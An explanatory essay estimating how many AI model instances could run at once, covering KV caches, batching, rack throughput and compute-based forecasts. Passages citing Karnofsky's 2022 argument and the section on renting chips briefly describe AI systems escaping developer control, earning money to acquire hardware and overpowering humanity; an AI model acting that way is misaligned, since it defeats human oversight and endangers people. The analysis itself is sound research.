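# How many AI instances could run in parallel, and what limits their coordination

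## What is a parallel instance, and what does it take to run one?

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and the company that runs the model then leaves them unchanged until it trains a new version. An instance is a single session that applies these weights to its own text, such as one conversation with a chatbot or one run of an automated coding tool. Because sessions read the weights without changing them, thousands can share one stored set, and adding another takes no further training. The number of instances that can run in parallel depends on how many chips there are, how much memory they have, and how fast each session needs to run.

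In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) ask whether the next few years could bring the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" described by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. The answer depends on two questions that are easily confused: how many instances could run at once, and how many can usefully work on one task.

The 2024 essay *Counting AGIs* explains why it matters how many instances can run. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the range of work people do.) If AGI is expensive to run, the world just after its invention looks much like the world before. If it is cheap, a hundred million copies, each as productive as a typical American worker, would have an effect similar to doubling the US workforce. How many instances can work together usefully has had less attention. According to *Economic impact of AI*, by the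 research group Epoch AI, a July 2026 report by the group's Phil Trammell addresses this question and suggests that even with millions of virtual researchers, our ability to divide, coordinate and recombine their work may cap progress. A large answer to one question implies very little about the other. A hundred million instances need no coordination if each helps a different person with a different letter, but they would need a great deal to work on one research problem.

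### Weights, tokens and context

Kimi K2.6, an openly available model that Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses as its test case, has about a trillion weights. Stored at half a byte each, they fill about 500 gigabytes. That is more than the fast memory of any one of the Nvidia chips Epoch AI considers, so a group of chips holds one copy of the weights and serves many sessions from it. People who write about this subject often say "copies" when they mean instances, but a data centre runs far more sessions than it stores copies of the weights.

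A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* assumes that people think at about 380 words a minute and converts eight hours of thought into 240,000 tokens, or 1.3 tokens per English word.

The context window is the most text, counted in tokens, that an instance can consider at once. It has to hold the instructions, the conversation so far, any files or search results the instance has opened, and its own earlier output. Anthropic's research tool had a 200,000-token window in mid-2025. By May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted up to a million tokens, or around 760,000 words.

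Instances of the same model differ only in their context and in some randomness in how the model picks each next token. Information an instance gathers during a session stays in its context, and other instances don't have it unless a person or program passes the text along.

### From instance to agent

Much of what follows concerns agents, which Anthropic defined as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop" when it described its research tool in June 2025 (quoted by the software developer Simon Willison). The model writes a request to use a tool, such as a web search or a test of some code. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the context. The model then reads the longer context and writes its next request, repeating the loop until it judges the task finished.

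One agent can also start others. In Anthropic's system, a lead agent (the general term is orchestrator) plans the work, splits it into parts and assigns each part to a subagent, with an objective, an output format and the boundaries of the task. Typically three to five subagents search at the same time, each with its own context window, and send condensed findings back to the lead agent, which combines them. Anthropic's example was a request to identify every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, which is easy to split by company.

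Each subagent is an instance, so counting instances is not the same as counting users or tasks. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that long, many-turn agent sessions now dominate the traffic of production systems, and such sessions often launch short-lived subagents that start with a fresh context.

The testing company Artificial Analysis measures how many agents a machine can serve at once, counting each session in progress as one "concurrent agent". Its benchmark replays recorded coding sessions of up to 200 turns. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*, the input to each request runs from about 5,000 to 131,000 tokens, with a mean near 27,000. Many of the outputs are only brief tool calls. After each tool call, the simulated agent pauses while the tool "runs", for about a second at the median and up to five seconds, and the chips work on other sessions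 in the meantime.

### Prefill, decode and the KV cache

Inference means running a trained model, as distinct from training it. It has two stages.

In the prefill stage, the chips process the whole input in parallel. In the decode stage, they produce the output one token at a time, because each new token depends on all the tokens before it. Without a record of earlier steps, the chips would have to reprocess the entire context for every new token, which would be very wasteful for an agent 27,000 tokens into a session.

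For each token already processed, the chips store the intermediate results that later tokens will need. Engineers call these results keys and values, so the store is known as the KV cache. Prefill fills the cache, and each decode step reads it and adds one entry. The cache also carries over between an agent's turns. When a search result comes back, the chips prefill only the new text and take the rest from memory. In the sessions that Quilici and colleagues released as a benchmark, the cache hit rate was over 95 percent.

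Instances share the weights, but each needs a cache for its own text, which grows with the length of the context. For Kimi K2.6, a cache of 8,000 tokens takes about 280 megabytes, so adding an instance with a context of that length takes very little memory compared with the 500 gigabytes of weights already in place. But when contexts run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, the caches for a few hundred sessions can take more memory than the weights.

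### Why chips serve instances in batches

Prefill keeps a chip's processors busy, but decode on its own leaves most of their computing capacity idle. *Taming Throughput-Latency Tradeoff in LLM Inference with Sarathi-Serve*, by Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues, explains that this happens because a decode step handles only one token per request.

The cause is the traffic between memory and processors. To write one token, the chips have to fetch the model's weights from memory, which takes much longer than the arithmetic they then do with them. If a hundred sessions are each waiting for their next token, the chips can fetch the weights once and use them for all hundred. Operators therefore group sessions into batches, and the batch size is the number of instances that one group of chips serves at the same time. Because the instances in a batch share this work, adding a hundredth costs little extra,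 although running one alone is very expensive.

The saving from adding instances to a batch eventually runs out, because each instance has its own cache to read and arithmetic to do, and at some batch size the processors have no idle time left. Epoch AI estimates that a rack of 72 chips handling short requests reaches that point at about 870 users, before allowing for real-world inefficiencies. Adding users beyond that point only slows the responses each user gets.

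An operator can therefore run many slow instances or fewer fast ones on the same chips. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) fixes a speed and then searches for the largest number of agents a system can sustain at that speed. For the model DeepSeek V4 Pro, the speeds are 20, 60 and 180 tokens per second per agent. Epoch AI takes 35 tokens per second as roughly the slowest speed users find acceptable. An estimate of the number of instances is incomplete without their speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI, gives both, projecting a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed.

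The number of agents a chip can serve depends heavily on memory as well as arithmetic capacity. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li finds that capacity to serve agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### Sessions, tokens and workers

Published estimates count three different things: sessions running at one moment, tokens per day, or human-equivalent workers. One human-equivalent worker is the amount of model output that matches a person's working day on tasks the model can do. Headlines tend to treat the three counts as interchangeable, but they can differ widely.

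Suppose a group of chips runs 1,000 sessions around the clock, each writing 35 tokens per second.

| Unit | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions at one moment | given | 1,000 |
| Output tokens per day | 1,000 × 35 × 86,400 seconds | about 3 billion |
| Full-time employees, by hours | 1,000 × 168 ÷ 40 | 4,200 |
| Workers, by human thinking speed | 3.02 billion ÷ 240,000 | 12,600 |
| Workers, by tokens needed per task | 3.02 billion ÷ 800,000 to 8 million | 380 to 3,800 |

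(The last two rows compare one day with one working day. Counting weekends would raise them by a further 40 percent.)

Suppose the operator switches to 500 sessions at 70 tokens per second on the same chips, which is possible if the chips were already fully busy. The number of sessions halves, and so does the number of employees estimated from hours, to 2,100. The tokens per day and both worker estimates based on tokens stay the same.

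The hours row is the simplest conversion. A week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40 of them, so an agent that never stops works as many hours as 4.2 employees. Li and Bye use this conversion when they write that the agents they project, which Epoch AI estimates at 33 to 171 million running concurrently, could match the weekly hours of 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a study by the evaluation group METR, counts a month of human work as 167 hours, which is about how many hours an agent works in a week.

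Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) mentions a run in which an AI worked on one large task from its MirrorCode benchmark for 19 days without human intervention, at a cost of $2,600. If it ran the whole time, that is 456 hours, or more than eleven working weeks. For most uses, though, 4.2 is a ceiling, because agents stop when they finish or need an answer from somebody. The figure also converts only hours, so it doesn't reflect Li and Bye's explicit points that agents can work much faster than people and that the quality of the work varies.

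Token totals need careful reading because they often combine input and output. Epoch AI cites a report that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or about 23 million per employee per day. Assuming 25,000 input tokens for every 1,000 output tokens, it estimates that only around 1 million of those 23 million were output. Dividing by the 240,000 tokens of a human working day gives each employee about a hundred digital colleagues if all tokens count, or about four if only output counts.

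Most of the input is also text that the model has already processed. According to *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026), agents used 7.3 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, while humans used 1.4 trillion, and the agents were mostly rereading earlier text. Artificial Analysis's benchmark sessions show how this rereading adds up. At a mean input of 27,000 tokens per turn, a session of 200 turns would register 5.4 million input tokens, though its context never held more than about 131,000 at once.

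People most want a count in human-equivalent workers, but that unit requires the most judgement. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 was handling about 19 trillion tokens a day. At 240,000 tokens per person per day, that is equivalent to about 80 million workers. This assumes that a GPT-5 token is worth as much as a token of human thought, so Epoch AI also converted by task. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5 typically needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens to do what takes a person an hour. That comes to 800,000 to 8 million tokens over an eight-hour day, which lowers the estimate to between 2.4 and 24 million workers. An older method divides a company's computing capacity by an estimate of the human brain's, and it gives about 100,000 workers for OpenAI.

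That is an 800-fold spread for one company in one month, and hardly any of it comes from uncertainty about chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is 7 million, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The conversion by task seems the best of the three because it starts from work that a model has done, but it holds only for tasks like the ones METR measured. GPT-5 translates text with far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest, and it could not do some jobs with any number of tokens, so the number of workers for those jobs is zero.

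## How many copies could the computers that trained a model run?

Training a large model takes far more operations than running one instance of it, so the same chips could run a very large number of instances once training ends. Most of the large estimates that people cite are based on this difference.

### The arithmetic

Processing a token takes about 2N operations, where an operation is a single addition or multiplication and N is the number of active parameters. Many models send each token through only part of their weights, so the active parameters are the weights used for a given token. The chips multiply by each active weight once and add the result to a running sum, which makes two operations per weight.

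Training takes about three times as many operations per token as running the model does. The chips do the same 2N operations and then work backwards through the model to find how each weight should change, which takes roughly another 4N. Training on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND operations.

If the training took T seconds, the cluster performed 6ND/T operations per second. Dividing by the cost of a token gives the rate at which the same cluster could generate text:

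(6ND / T) ÷ 2N = 3D / T tokens per second

N cancels because a bigger model takes more compute to run but also needed a proportionally bigger cluster to train on the same text in the same time. Chips that took 100 days to train a model on D tokens could use it to generate 3D tokens in the next 100 days.

Suppose D is 20 trillion tokens and T is 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. These inputs don't describe any particular model. The result is 60 trillion ÷ 8.64 million, or about 6.9 million tokens per second. Ten tokens per second, the slower speed in the table below, is a little faster than Epoch AI's figure for human thought.

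The formula also assumes that the chips use the same share of their theoretical capacity when generating text as when training. In practice they use less when generating text, because decoding leaves processors waiting for memory. Dividing by four roughly allows for this.

| | Equal utilisation | A quarter of the utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second, whole cluster | 6.9 million | 1.7 million |
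| Instances at 10 tokens per second | 690,000 | 170,000 |
| Instances at 50 tokens per second | 140,000 | 35,000 |

The right allowance for inefficiency depends on the hardware. *Counting AGIs* draws on Benjamin Todd's estimate that Nvidia's H100 chip runs at about 15 percent of its theoretical maximum when generating text. Todd thought that future chips might approach 50 percent, which would remove much of the efficiency penalty.

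### From Karnofsky to "millions of instances"

Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made an early version of the argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on the blog Cold Takes. He argued that AI systems would not need superhuman intelligence to overpower humanity, because systems of human ability could be numerous enough. He assumed that training the first such system takes 10^30 operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second. The computation used for training could then run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. Karnofsky concluded that the developer could run several hundred million copies for about a year each, a number equal to 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population.

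N does not cancel in this version, because Karnofsky took the training and running figures from separate estimates in a report by Ajeya Cotra, and the running estimate was based on the human brain. Together, the two figures look optimistic for a language model. Chinchilla scaling, a common rule of thumb, gives a model about 20 training tokens per parameter. Under that rule, 10^30 operations would train a model of about 91 trillion parameters, which would need about 1.8 × 10^14 operations to write each token. A copy limited to 10^14 operations per second would take almost two seconds per token. If each copy wrote ten tokens per second, 10^30 operations would run about 17 million copies for a year.

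Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, applied the argument to an actual model, GPT-4. He started from an estimate of 3 × 10^25 training operations over 115 days, or 3 × 10^18 operations per second. Chinchilla scaling suggested about 500 billion parameters, so each token would take 10^12 operations and the cluster could generate 3 million tokens per second. That is enough to run 300,000 copies at ten tokens per second each. With 20 training tokens per parameter, or 10 trillion in total, the 3D/T formula gives the same answer.

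Davidson expected GPT-5 to allow 3 million copies and GPT-6 30 million, assuming that each generation would have ten times the parameters and ten times the training data of the last. Training compute then grows a hundredfold per generation, but the number of copies grows only tenfold because it is proportional to the amount of training data.

Dario Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* popularized the idea that the resources used to train a powerful model could run "millions of instances of it". Amodei wrote that this number matched projected cluster sizes for about 2027, and that each instance could work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He gave no calculation for the number of instances. In a footnote on speed, he wrote that models could already read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20 seconds, and that the effects of larger models and faster chips on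 speed had so far roughly cancelled out.

Writing a page of about 500 words in 20 seconds takes about 33 tokens per second. By the formula, running a million instances at that speed, as the claim requires, would need a 100-day training run on about 95 trillion tokens at equal utilisation, or about 380 trillion if inference ran at a quarter of training's utilisation. That is a much larger run than the example above, though not absurdly large for a forecast about 2027. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei repeats the claim but adds that the response time of the physical world, or of the software an instance uses, may slow the instance down.

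### Five methods, one essay

*Counting AGIs* collects these estimates, along with one by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who expected the equivalent of perhaps 100 million people. It then adds its own estimates, using several methods that all divide the available computing capacity by the amount needed to run one AGI. It infers the available capacity from the size of a 100-day training run, except where it starts from a projected stock of chips.

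| Method in *Counting AGIs* | Main assumption | Number of AGIs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ratio, from GPT-3 | A training run always costs 900 billion times as much as one token of output | 7,800 to 90,000 |
| Fixed ratio, from GPT-4 | As above, with GPT-4's own ratio and a tenth of its weights active | 518,000 to 5.9 million |
| Flat running cost | 675,000 GPT-4s at first, then growth in proportion to training compute | 7.8 million in 2025, 6.1 billion in 2030 |
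| Chips | 102 million H100s or their equivalent in 2030, running a model 100 times the size of GPT-4 | 20 to 225 million |

(The essay also has a method based on the brain, and a final one that adjusts the others for how much a model achieves per token.)

Part of the spread comes from the assumed speed of one AGI. The essay uses four speeds, from 1.16 tokens per second, the rate of human typing, to 13.33, converted from Davidson's ten words per second. Going from the slowest speed to the fastest changes the count by a factor of eleven.

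The rest comes mostly from hidden assumptions about D. GPT-3's ratio of 900 billion is 3D for a model trained on 300 billion tokens. Keeping that ratio fixed assumes that a 2030 model will train on no more text than GPT-3 did, so the count stays below 100,000 however large the training run is. *Counting AGIs* describes this as its least appealing method. The inputs for GPT-4 imply about 20 trillion training tokens and give the same 6.9 million tokens per second as the example above.

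The method that assumes flat running costs errs in the other direction. It relies on Aschenbrenner's observation that GPT-4 cost its users no more per token than GPT-3 had at its release. But the price of an operation falls as chips improve, so a model can cost the same per token while using many more operations. The essay assumes that the number of operations per token stays flat, so its population grows as fast as training compute, about 9,000-fold between GPT-4 and its projected run for 2030. If parameters and data grew together, as Davidson assumed, D would grow only about 95-fold, and the estimate would fall from 6.1 billion AGIs to 64 million.

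All these figures are based on the assumption that a model's token does as much work as a person's. The essay's last method drops this assumption and covers models that need 10 to 100,000 times as many tokens as a human for the same work. For these models, the chip-based estimate at human reading speed falls from 49.5 million AGIs to between 4.95 million and 495.

*Counting AGIs* gives a final range of tens of thousands to hundreds of millions of copies, with most methods pointing to the higher end. Its average is 61 million after the most extreme results are excluded. That average deserves little weight because it combines estimates for different years, from 2025 to 2035, and from methods that contradict one another.

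### What current training does to the formula

The formula describes pretraining, in which a model learns from a fixed body of text. Developers now follow it with large amounts of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make successful behaviour more likely. Each attempt is inference, which takes 2N operations per token, and training on a token takes another 6N. If the model generates R tokens and is trained on all of them, the total rises by 8NR and the cluster's capacity becomes (3D + 4R)/T.

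If training used 20 trillion tokens of pretraining and, say, 5 trillion of reinforcement learning in the same 100 days, the computers could run the model at 9.3 million tokens per second, a third more than before. The formula still applies, but D alone no longer determines the answer. The chips are also unlikely to be idle when a model is finished. A developer that used all of them to run instances would have to stop reinforcement learning on its next model.

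Pretraining has also become a weaker guide to what each instance can do. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities.

Long contexts reduce the number of copies that can run. The 2N rule omits the computation that relates each new token to earlier ones, which grows with the length of the context, and the KV caches can fill a chip's memory before its processors are fully used. Reading also takes computation, so an instance that reads three new tokens for every one it writes spends only about a quarter of its operations on writing.

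The size of the training run is the input that has changed most recently. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used under 10^26 operations. Outside estimates had typically been too high. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, backslashN adds that Anthropic staff confirmed the total includes reinforcement learning.

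Vladimir Nesov, another participant in backslashN's thread, revised a guess about the Claude Opus 4 models in response. The revision shows how lower training compute affects the number of instances.

| | Nesov's earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Training tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
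| Training operations | 3 × 10^26 | 7 × 10^25 |
| H100 chips, or the equivalent | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Instances at 10 tokens per second, if training took 100 days | 2.7 million | 940,000 |

(The last row applies 3D/T at equal utilisation. Dividing by four leaves 680,000 and 230,000.)

These are an outsider's guesses, and Kaplan's "most" doesn't rule out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26. But the revised figures are close to the illustrative example and fall short of "millions". For a fixed stock of chips, the disclosure instead raises the estimate. If the model has 450 billion active parameters instead of 650 billion, each token takes less compute, so the same chips can generate about 44 percent more tokens.

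The training run is therefore becoming a poor stand-in for a developer's computing capacity. Kaplan attributes the low figures to better algorithms, which he says have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, he thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 operations, although it would still need vast computing capacity for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. In that case, the formula would give roughly the same number of instances each year even as the developer's data centres grew.

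### The chips a developer owns, and those it could rent

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had computing capacity equal to 1.7 million H100s in 2025 and used about half of it to serve users and the rest for research, including training. The half that served users is about 34 times the 25,000 chips in Nesov's revised guess, though this ratio is only a rough indication because the guess concerns another company's model. Epoch AI also notes that a million H100s could carry out dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at once.

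Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Renting 25,000 H100s for 100 days, at an illustrative $2 per chip per hour, would cost $120 million, or a little over 1 percent of that.

*Counting AGIs* adjusts for chips beyond those used in the training run, but only by a factor of two. It argues that developers spend about half their computing on training and half on inference, so a developer that stopped training would double its capacity for inference. But the training half also covers many experiments besides the run that produced the released model.

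One commenter on the essay proposed also counting all the chips an AI company could rent. In the commenter's example, company A has an AGI that can do any remote job, and company C rents out computing. Company A can turn computing directly into revenue, so it outbids C's other customers and uses the profits to rent more, until most of the world's chips are running its AGI. If company B also has an AGI, A and B bid against each other, but C's chips run AGIs whoever wins. Leaked weights or an AGI escaping its developer's control could lead to the same result. Karnofsky had already suggested in 2022 that the first copies could earn money to rent more hardware and so reach a population of billions.

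*Counting AGIs* had argued that rivals would already be competing for the available chips and that a government project might refuse to use outside ones for security reasons. Its defence in the comments was that an AGI might take a substantial time to spread to most of the world's computers. Long-term contracts would tie up some capacity, and the developer's access would grow at an unknown rate. Another commenter added that A's revenue would depend on how quickly its customers decided to buy.

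The essay also listed events that might hold AI at roughly human level for years, such as a government pause or a war that cut off the supply of new chips. The first commenter replied that none of these would necessarily stop anyone from running an existing model on existing chips. That seems right, which leaves contracts and customers as the main obstacles. They could matter a great deal in the first months but would matter less as contracts expired.

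Readers of Karnofsky's essay worried, conversely, that a developer who rented chips and spent 99 percent of its budget on training would have almost nothing left to run the trained model. One reply was that investors who had paid to train a speculative system would probably pay at least as much again to run one that worked.

A leading developer already has a sizable share of the world's AI chips, which limits how much it could gain by renting more. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used under half. Had OpenAI rented every other AI chip in the world, its capacity would have grown about seven- to tenfold. Moving from the chips used for a single training run to those OpenAI already used to serve its customers makes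 a bigger difference, about 34-fold on the rough comparison above, without renting any more chips.

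## How many instances can one rack of chips serve?

Kimi K2.6 uses 32 billion of its trillion weights for each token, so by the 2N rule a token takes 64 billion operations. A GB200 rack, which links 72 of Nvidia's chips, can perform up to 720 quadrillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers. At that speed it could process up to 11 million tokens per second, enough for about 320,000 instances at 35 tokens per second each.

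No real rack comes close to that, because the 2N rule leaves out the extra work that long contexts require and the time chips spend waiting for memory. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* accounts for both, and its results imply about 11,000 instances per rack when inputs are short and a few hundred when they are very long.

### Computing time and data-moving time

Chips can compute and move data at the same time, so Epoch AI's calculation rests on the simplifying assumption that each stage takes as long as the slower of the two.

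In the standard case, B users each send 8,000 tokens of input and get 1,000 tokens of output. For prefill, the computing time is:

B × input tokens × (2N ÷ 4-bit speed + A ÷ 8-bit speed)

N is the number of active parameters, as before. A is the number of operations per token for attention, the step that relates a token to the rest of its context:

A = 2 × (d_k + d_v) × context length × heads × layers

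Here d_k and d_v are the sizes of one key and one value, and heads are the separate attention calculations within each layer. For 8,000 tokens of input, prefill takes about 1 millisecond of the rack's time per user. The weights account for 0.7 of that and attention for the rest.

The rack also has to move the weights to the processors from its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory next to the chips. Moving 500 gigabytes at 576 terabytes per second takes 0.9 milliseconds, however many users there are. Writing each user's KV cache adds almost no time. With more than one user, computing takes longer than moving data, so computing speed limits prefill.

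In decode, the rack has to read both the weights and every user's cache at each step:

time per step = (weight bytes + B × context length × cache bytes per token) ÷ bandwidth

Each token uses only 3 percent of the weights, but different tokens use different weights, so a large batch uses nearly all of them. Over 1,000 steps, reading the weights takes 868 milliseconds in total, and reading the caches adds 0.5 milliseconds per user. Computation takes only about 0.5 milliseconds per user, so memory bandwidth limits decode.

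Prefill therefore leaves bandwidth idle while decode leaves processors idle, so operators use chunked prefill, which splits new inputs into pieces and processes them while data for other users' outputs is loading from memory. A full cycle then takes 1.5B milliseconds of computing or 869 + 0.5B milliseconds of data movement, whichever is longer. The two are equal when B is about 870.

| Users on the rack | Output tokens per second, whole rack | Per user |
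|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,150 | 1,150 |
| 100 | 109,000 | 1,090 |
| 870 | 667,000 | 770 |
| 5,000 | 667,000 | 133 |

(These speeds assume perfect hardware and software. Real ones are much lower.)

When a rack goes from serving one user to serving 870, each user's speed falls by only a third, while the rack's total output rises almost 600-fold. The rack can run more than 870 instances, but adding them doesn't raise its total output any further.

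With inputs of 25,000 tokens, output stops rising at only about 130 users because of attention, the step that relates each token to the text before it. Doubling an input's length doubles both the number of tokens and the amount of earlier text to relate each one to, so the computation for attention grows with the square of the length.

Epoch AI also accounts for speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all in one pass. Each correct prediction saves one reading of the large model's weights. Good implementations can triple decoding speed for a given number of users, but overall throughput rises only 1.6- to 2-fold because prefill doesn't get faster. The gain disappears once the processors are fully busy, because checking the predictions takes computation.

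### From theory to real racks

These formulas overestimated throughput fivefold on average when Epoch AI compared them with experiments. Epoch AI therefore fitted three corrections to 111 measured runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to share K2.6's architecture. With these corrections, chips reach about 65 percent of their stated computing speed and 30 percent of their stated bandwidth, and each step has 5 milliseconds of overhead. The bandwidth figure looks low partly because it also accounts for the time chips spend passing data to one another.

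These corrections lower a GB200 rack's maximum output from a little over 600,000 tokens per second to 400,000. This is something of an extrapolation, because the largest experiments used far fewer chips than a full rack.

Epoch AI then applied the estimate to the roughly 48,000 GB200 and GB300 racks sold by the end of 2025. Dividing its results by the number of racks shows how much the figure per rack depends on input length.

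| Input per request | Output of all the racks, tokens per second | Average per rack | Instances per rack at 35 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 420,000 | 12,000 |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 125,000 | 3,600 |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 10,000 | 300 |

The inputs in the last row are 16 times as long as those in the first, but output falls 40-fold because prefill time grows faster than input length. Scaling the prefill figures up to 128,000 tokens increases the part that depends on the weights 16-fold, to about 11 milliseconds, and attention 256-fold, to roughly 75 milliseconds. Even at full efficiency, a rack could then take in only about a dozen new requests per second.

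The number of instances also depends on the model. Epoch AI guesses from prices that GPT-5.5 is significantly larger than Kimi K2.6. If so, a rack would serve fewer instances of GPT-5.5. Developers of closed models don't publish the details needed to check this.

### How many caches fit in memory

Memory size separately limits how many instances a rack can serve. Kimi K2.6's cache takes 35 kilobytes per token. It is this small because the model stores a compressed version of the keys and values, which adds computation to the attention step. A GB200 rack has 13.4 terabytes of HBM, and the weights take half a terabyte, which leaves 12.9 terabytes for caches.

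| Context of each session | Cache per session | Sessions in a GB200 rack | Sessions in a GB300 rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 0.28 GB | 46,000 | 72,000 |
| 27,000 tokens | 0.95 GB | 13,700 | 21,400 |
| 142,000 tokens | 5.0 GB | 2,600 | 4,100 |
| 256,000 tokens, the model's maximum | 9.0 GB | 1,440 | 2,250 |

(The GB300 rack has 20.7 terabytes of HBM and the same bandwidth.)

An agent moves between rows as it works, because its context grows. NVIDIA (2026) plots this growth for 230 recorded sessions of coding and office work from MLPerf Endpoints, a benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The median context was about 30,000 tokens at the model's first response and about 200,000 by its 300th. A GB200 rack running Kimi K2.6 could hold about 12,000 sessions at 30,000 tokens each, but only 1,800 at 200,000.

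When the rack has to read long inputs from the beginning, processing speed limits the number of sessions more than memory does. The memory could hold about 2,900 sessions of 128,000 tokens, but the processors could keep only about 300 of them running at 35 tokens per second. However, agents rarely need the chips to read everything from the beginning.

### Coding agents and reused text

Epoch AI treated each request as a single exchange, in which the chips process the whole input from scratch. That suits a question to a chatbot but not a coding agent, because most of the input in each of an agent's requests repeats earlier ones.

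The best public record of this pattern is AgentX, a benchmark that Quilici and colleagues released in August 2026. It contains 393 sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, according to *AgentX Benchmark Datasets*, a page by SemiAnalysis, the chip research company behind the benchmark. The median request has 142,000 tokens of input and 444 of output, or about 320 tokens read for each one written. The agent started subagents in 44 percent of the sessions.

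SemiAnalysis recorded the sessions with a program that sat between Claude Code and the model and logged the length and timing of each request. To protect the users' work, it replaced the text with a code for each block of 64 tokens, which shows where a request repeats an earlier one. The benchmark fills the blocks with synthetic text, replays the sessions on the system under test, and measures performance for an hour. The replay keeps the original timing of tool calls, pauses and parallel subagents.

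The AgentX sessions are probably longer than most. SemiAnalysis' *A Brief Overview of Agentic Workloads* describes them as the company's own internal traces, and AgentX leaves out sessions with fewer than 20 requests. The mean input in Artificial Analysis's benchmark is 27,000 tokens, less than a fifth of the AgentX median. AgentX also excludes sessions with more than 10 subagents running at once, so it has little bearing on very large groups of agents.

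Operators avoid most of the rereading by keeping each session's KV cache between turns, which is called prefix caching. At AgentX's hit rate of over 95 percent, the median request has at most about 7,100 new tokens to prefill.

Epoch AI's formulas and efficiencies give a rough idea of how much this saves on a GB200 rack running Kimi K2.6.

| Median AgentX request | Whole input read afresh | 95 percent reused |
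|---|---|---|
| Tokens to prefill | 142,000 | 7,100 |
| Rack's computing time for prefill | 160 ms | 8 ms |
| Rack's time reading the cache to write 444 tokens | 13 ms | 13 ms |

When agents reuse their context, prefill drops from by far the largest share of processing time to a smaller share than reading the cache. Epoch AI's figure of 500 million tokens per second for long inputs is therefore much too low for these agents, perhaps by a factor of ten. It is still a fair estimate for long documents that a model reads once.

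But the saving depends on keeping the cache somewhere until the next request arrives. While an agent waits for a test to run, its cache sits unused in memory. If the operator deletes it to make room, the chips have to prefill the whole context again when the agent returns. The same happens when an agent shortens its history to fit the context window, because the stored cache no longer matches the text.

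One option is to move waiting caches to cheaper, slower storage. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) describes a test in which the storage company WEKA and the cloud provider Nebius ran 512 active coding sessions on eight Nvidia B300 chips for eight hours. With HBM alone, 60 percent of the prefill work went to text the system had already processed. Adding a shared store of solid-state drives raised output per chip 3.7-fold and increased the share of successful requests that got a first token within five seconds from 44 to 97 percent. WEKA sells this kind of storage, so the size of the gain may not be typical, but repeated work is to be expected when caches outgrow the memory.

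### Many slow instances or a few fast ones

With reuse, the rack's memory has room for 2,600 sessions of the AgentX median length, but a speed requirement can lower the number served well below that. To write one token for each of the 2,600 sessions, the rack has to read all 13.4 terabytes in its memory. At 30 percent of the stated bandwidth this takes 78 milliseconds, and with 5 milliseconds of overhead each session gets about 12 tokens per second. To go faster, the rack has to read fewer caches per step.

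| Tokens per second, each session | Sessions of 142,000 tokens | Tokens per second, whole rack |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2,600 | 31,000 |
| 20 | 1,460 | 29,000 |
| 35 | 720 | 25,000 |
| 60 | 305 | 18,000 |
| 100 | 73 | 7,300 |

(The table applies Epoch AI's corrected figures to decode alone, with every session writing at once.)

Tripling the speed from 20 to 60 tokens per second cuts the number of sessions almost fivefold. The weights and the overhead take about 8 milliseconds per step regardless of the number of sessions, which is half of the time available at 60 tokens per second and all of it at about 125.

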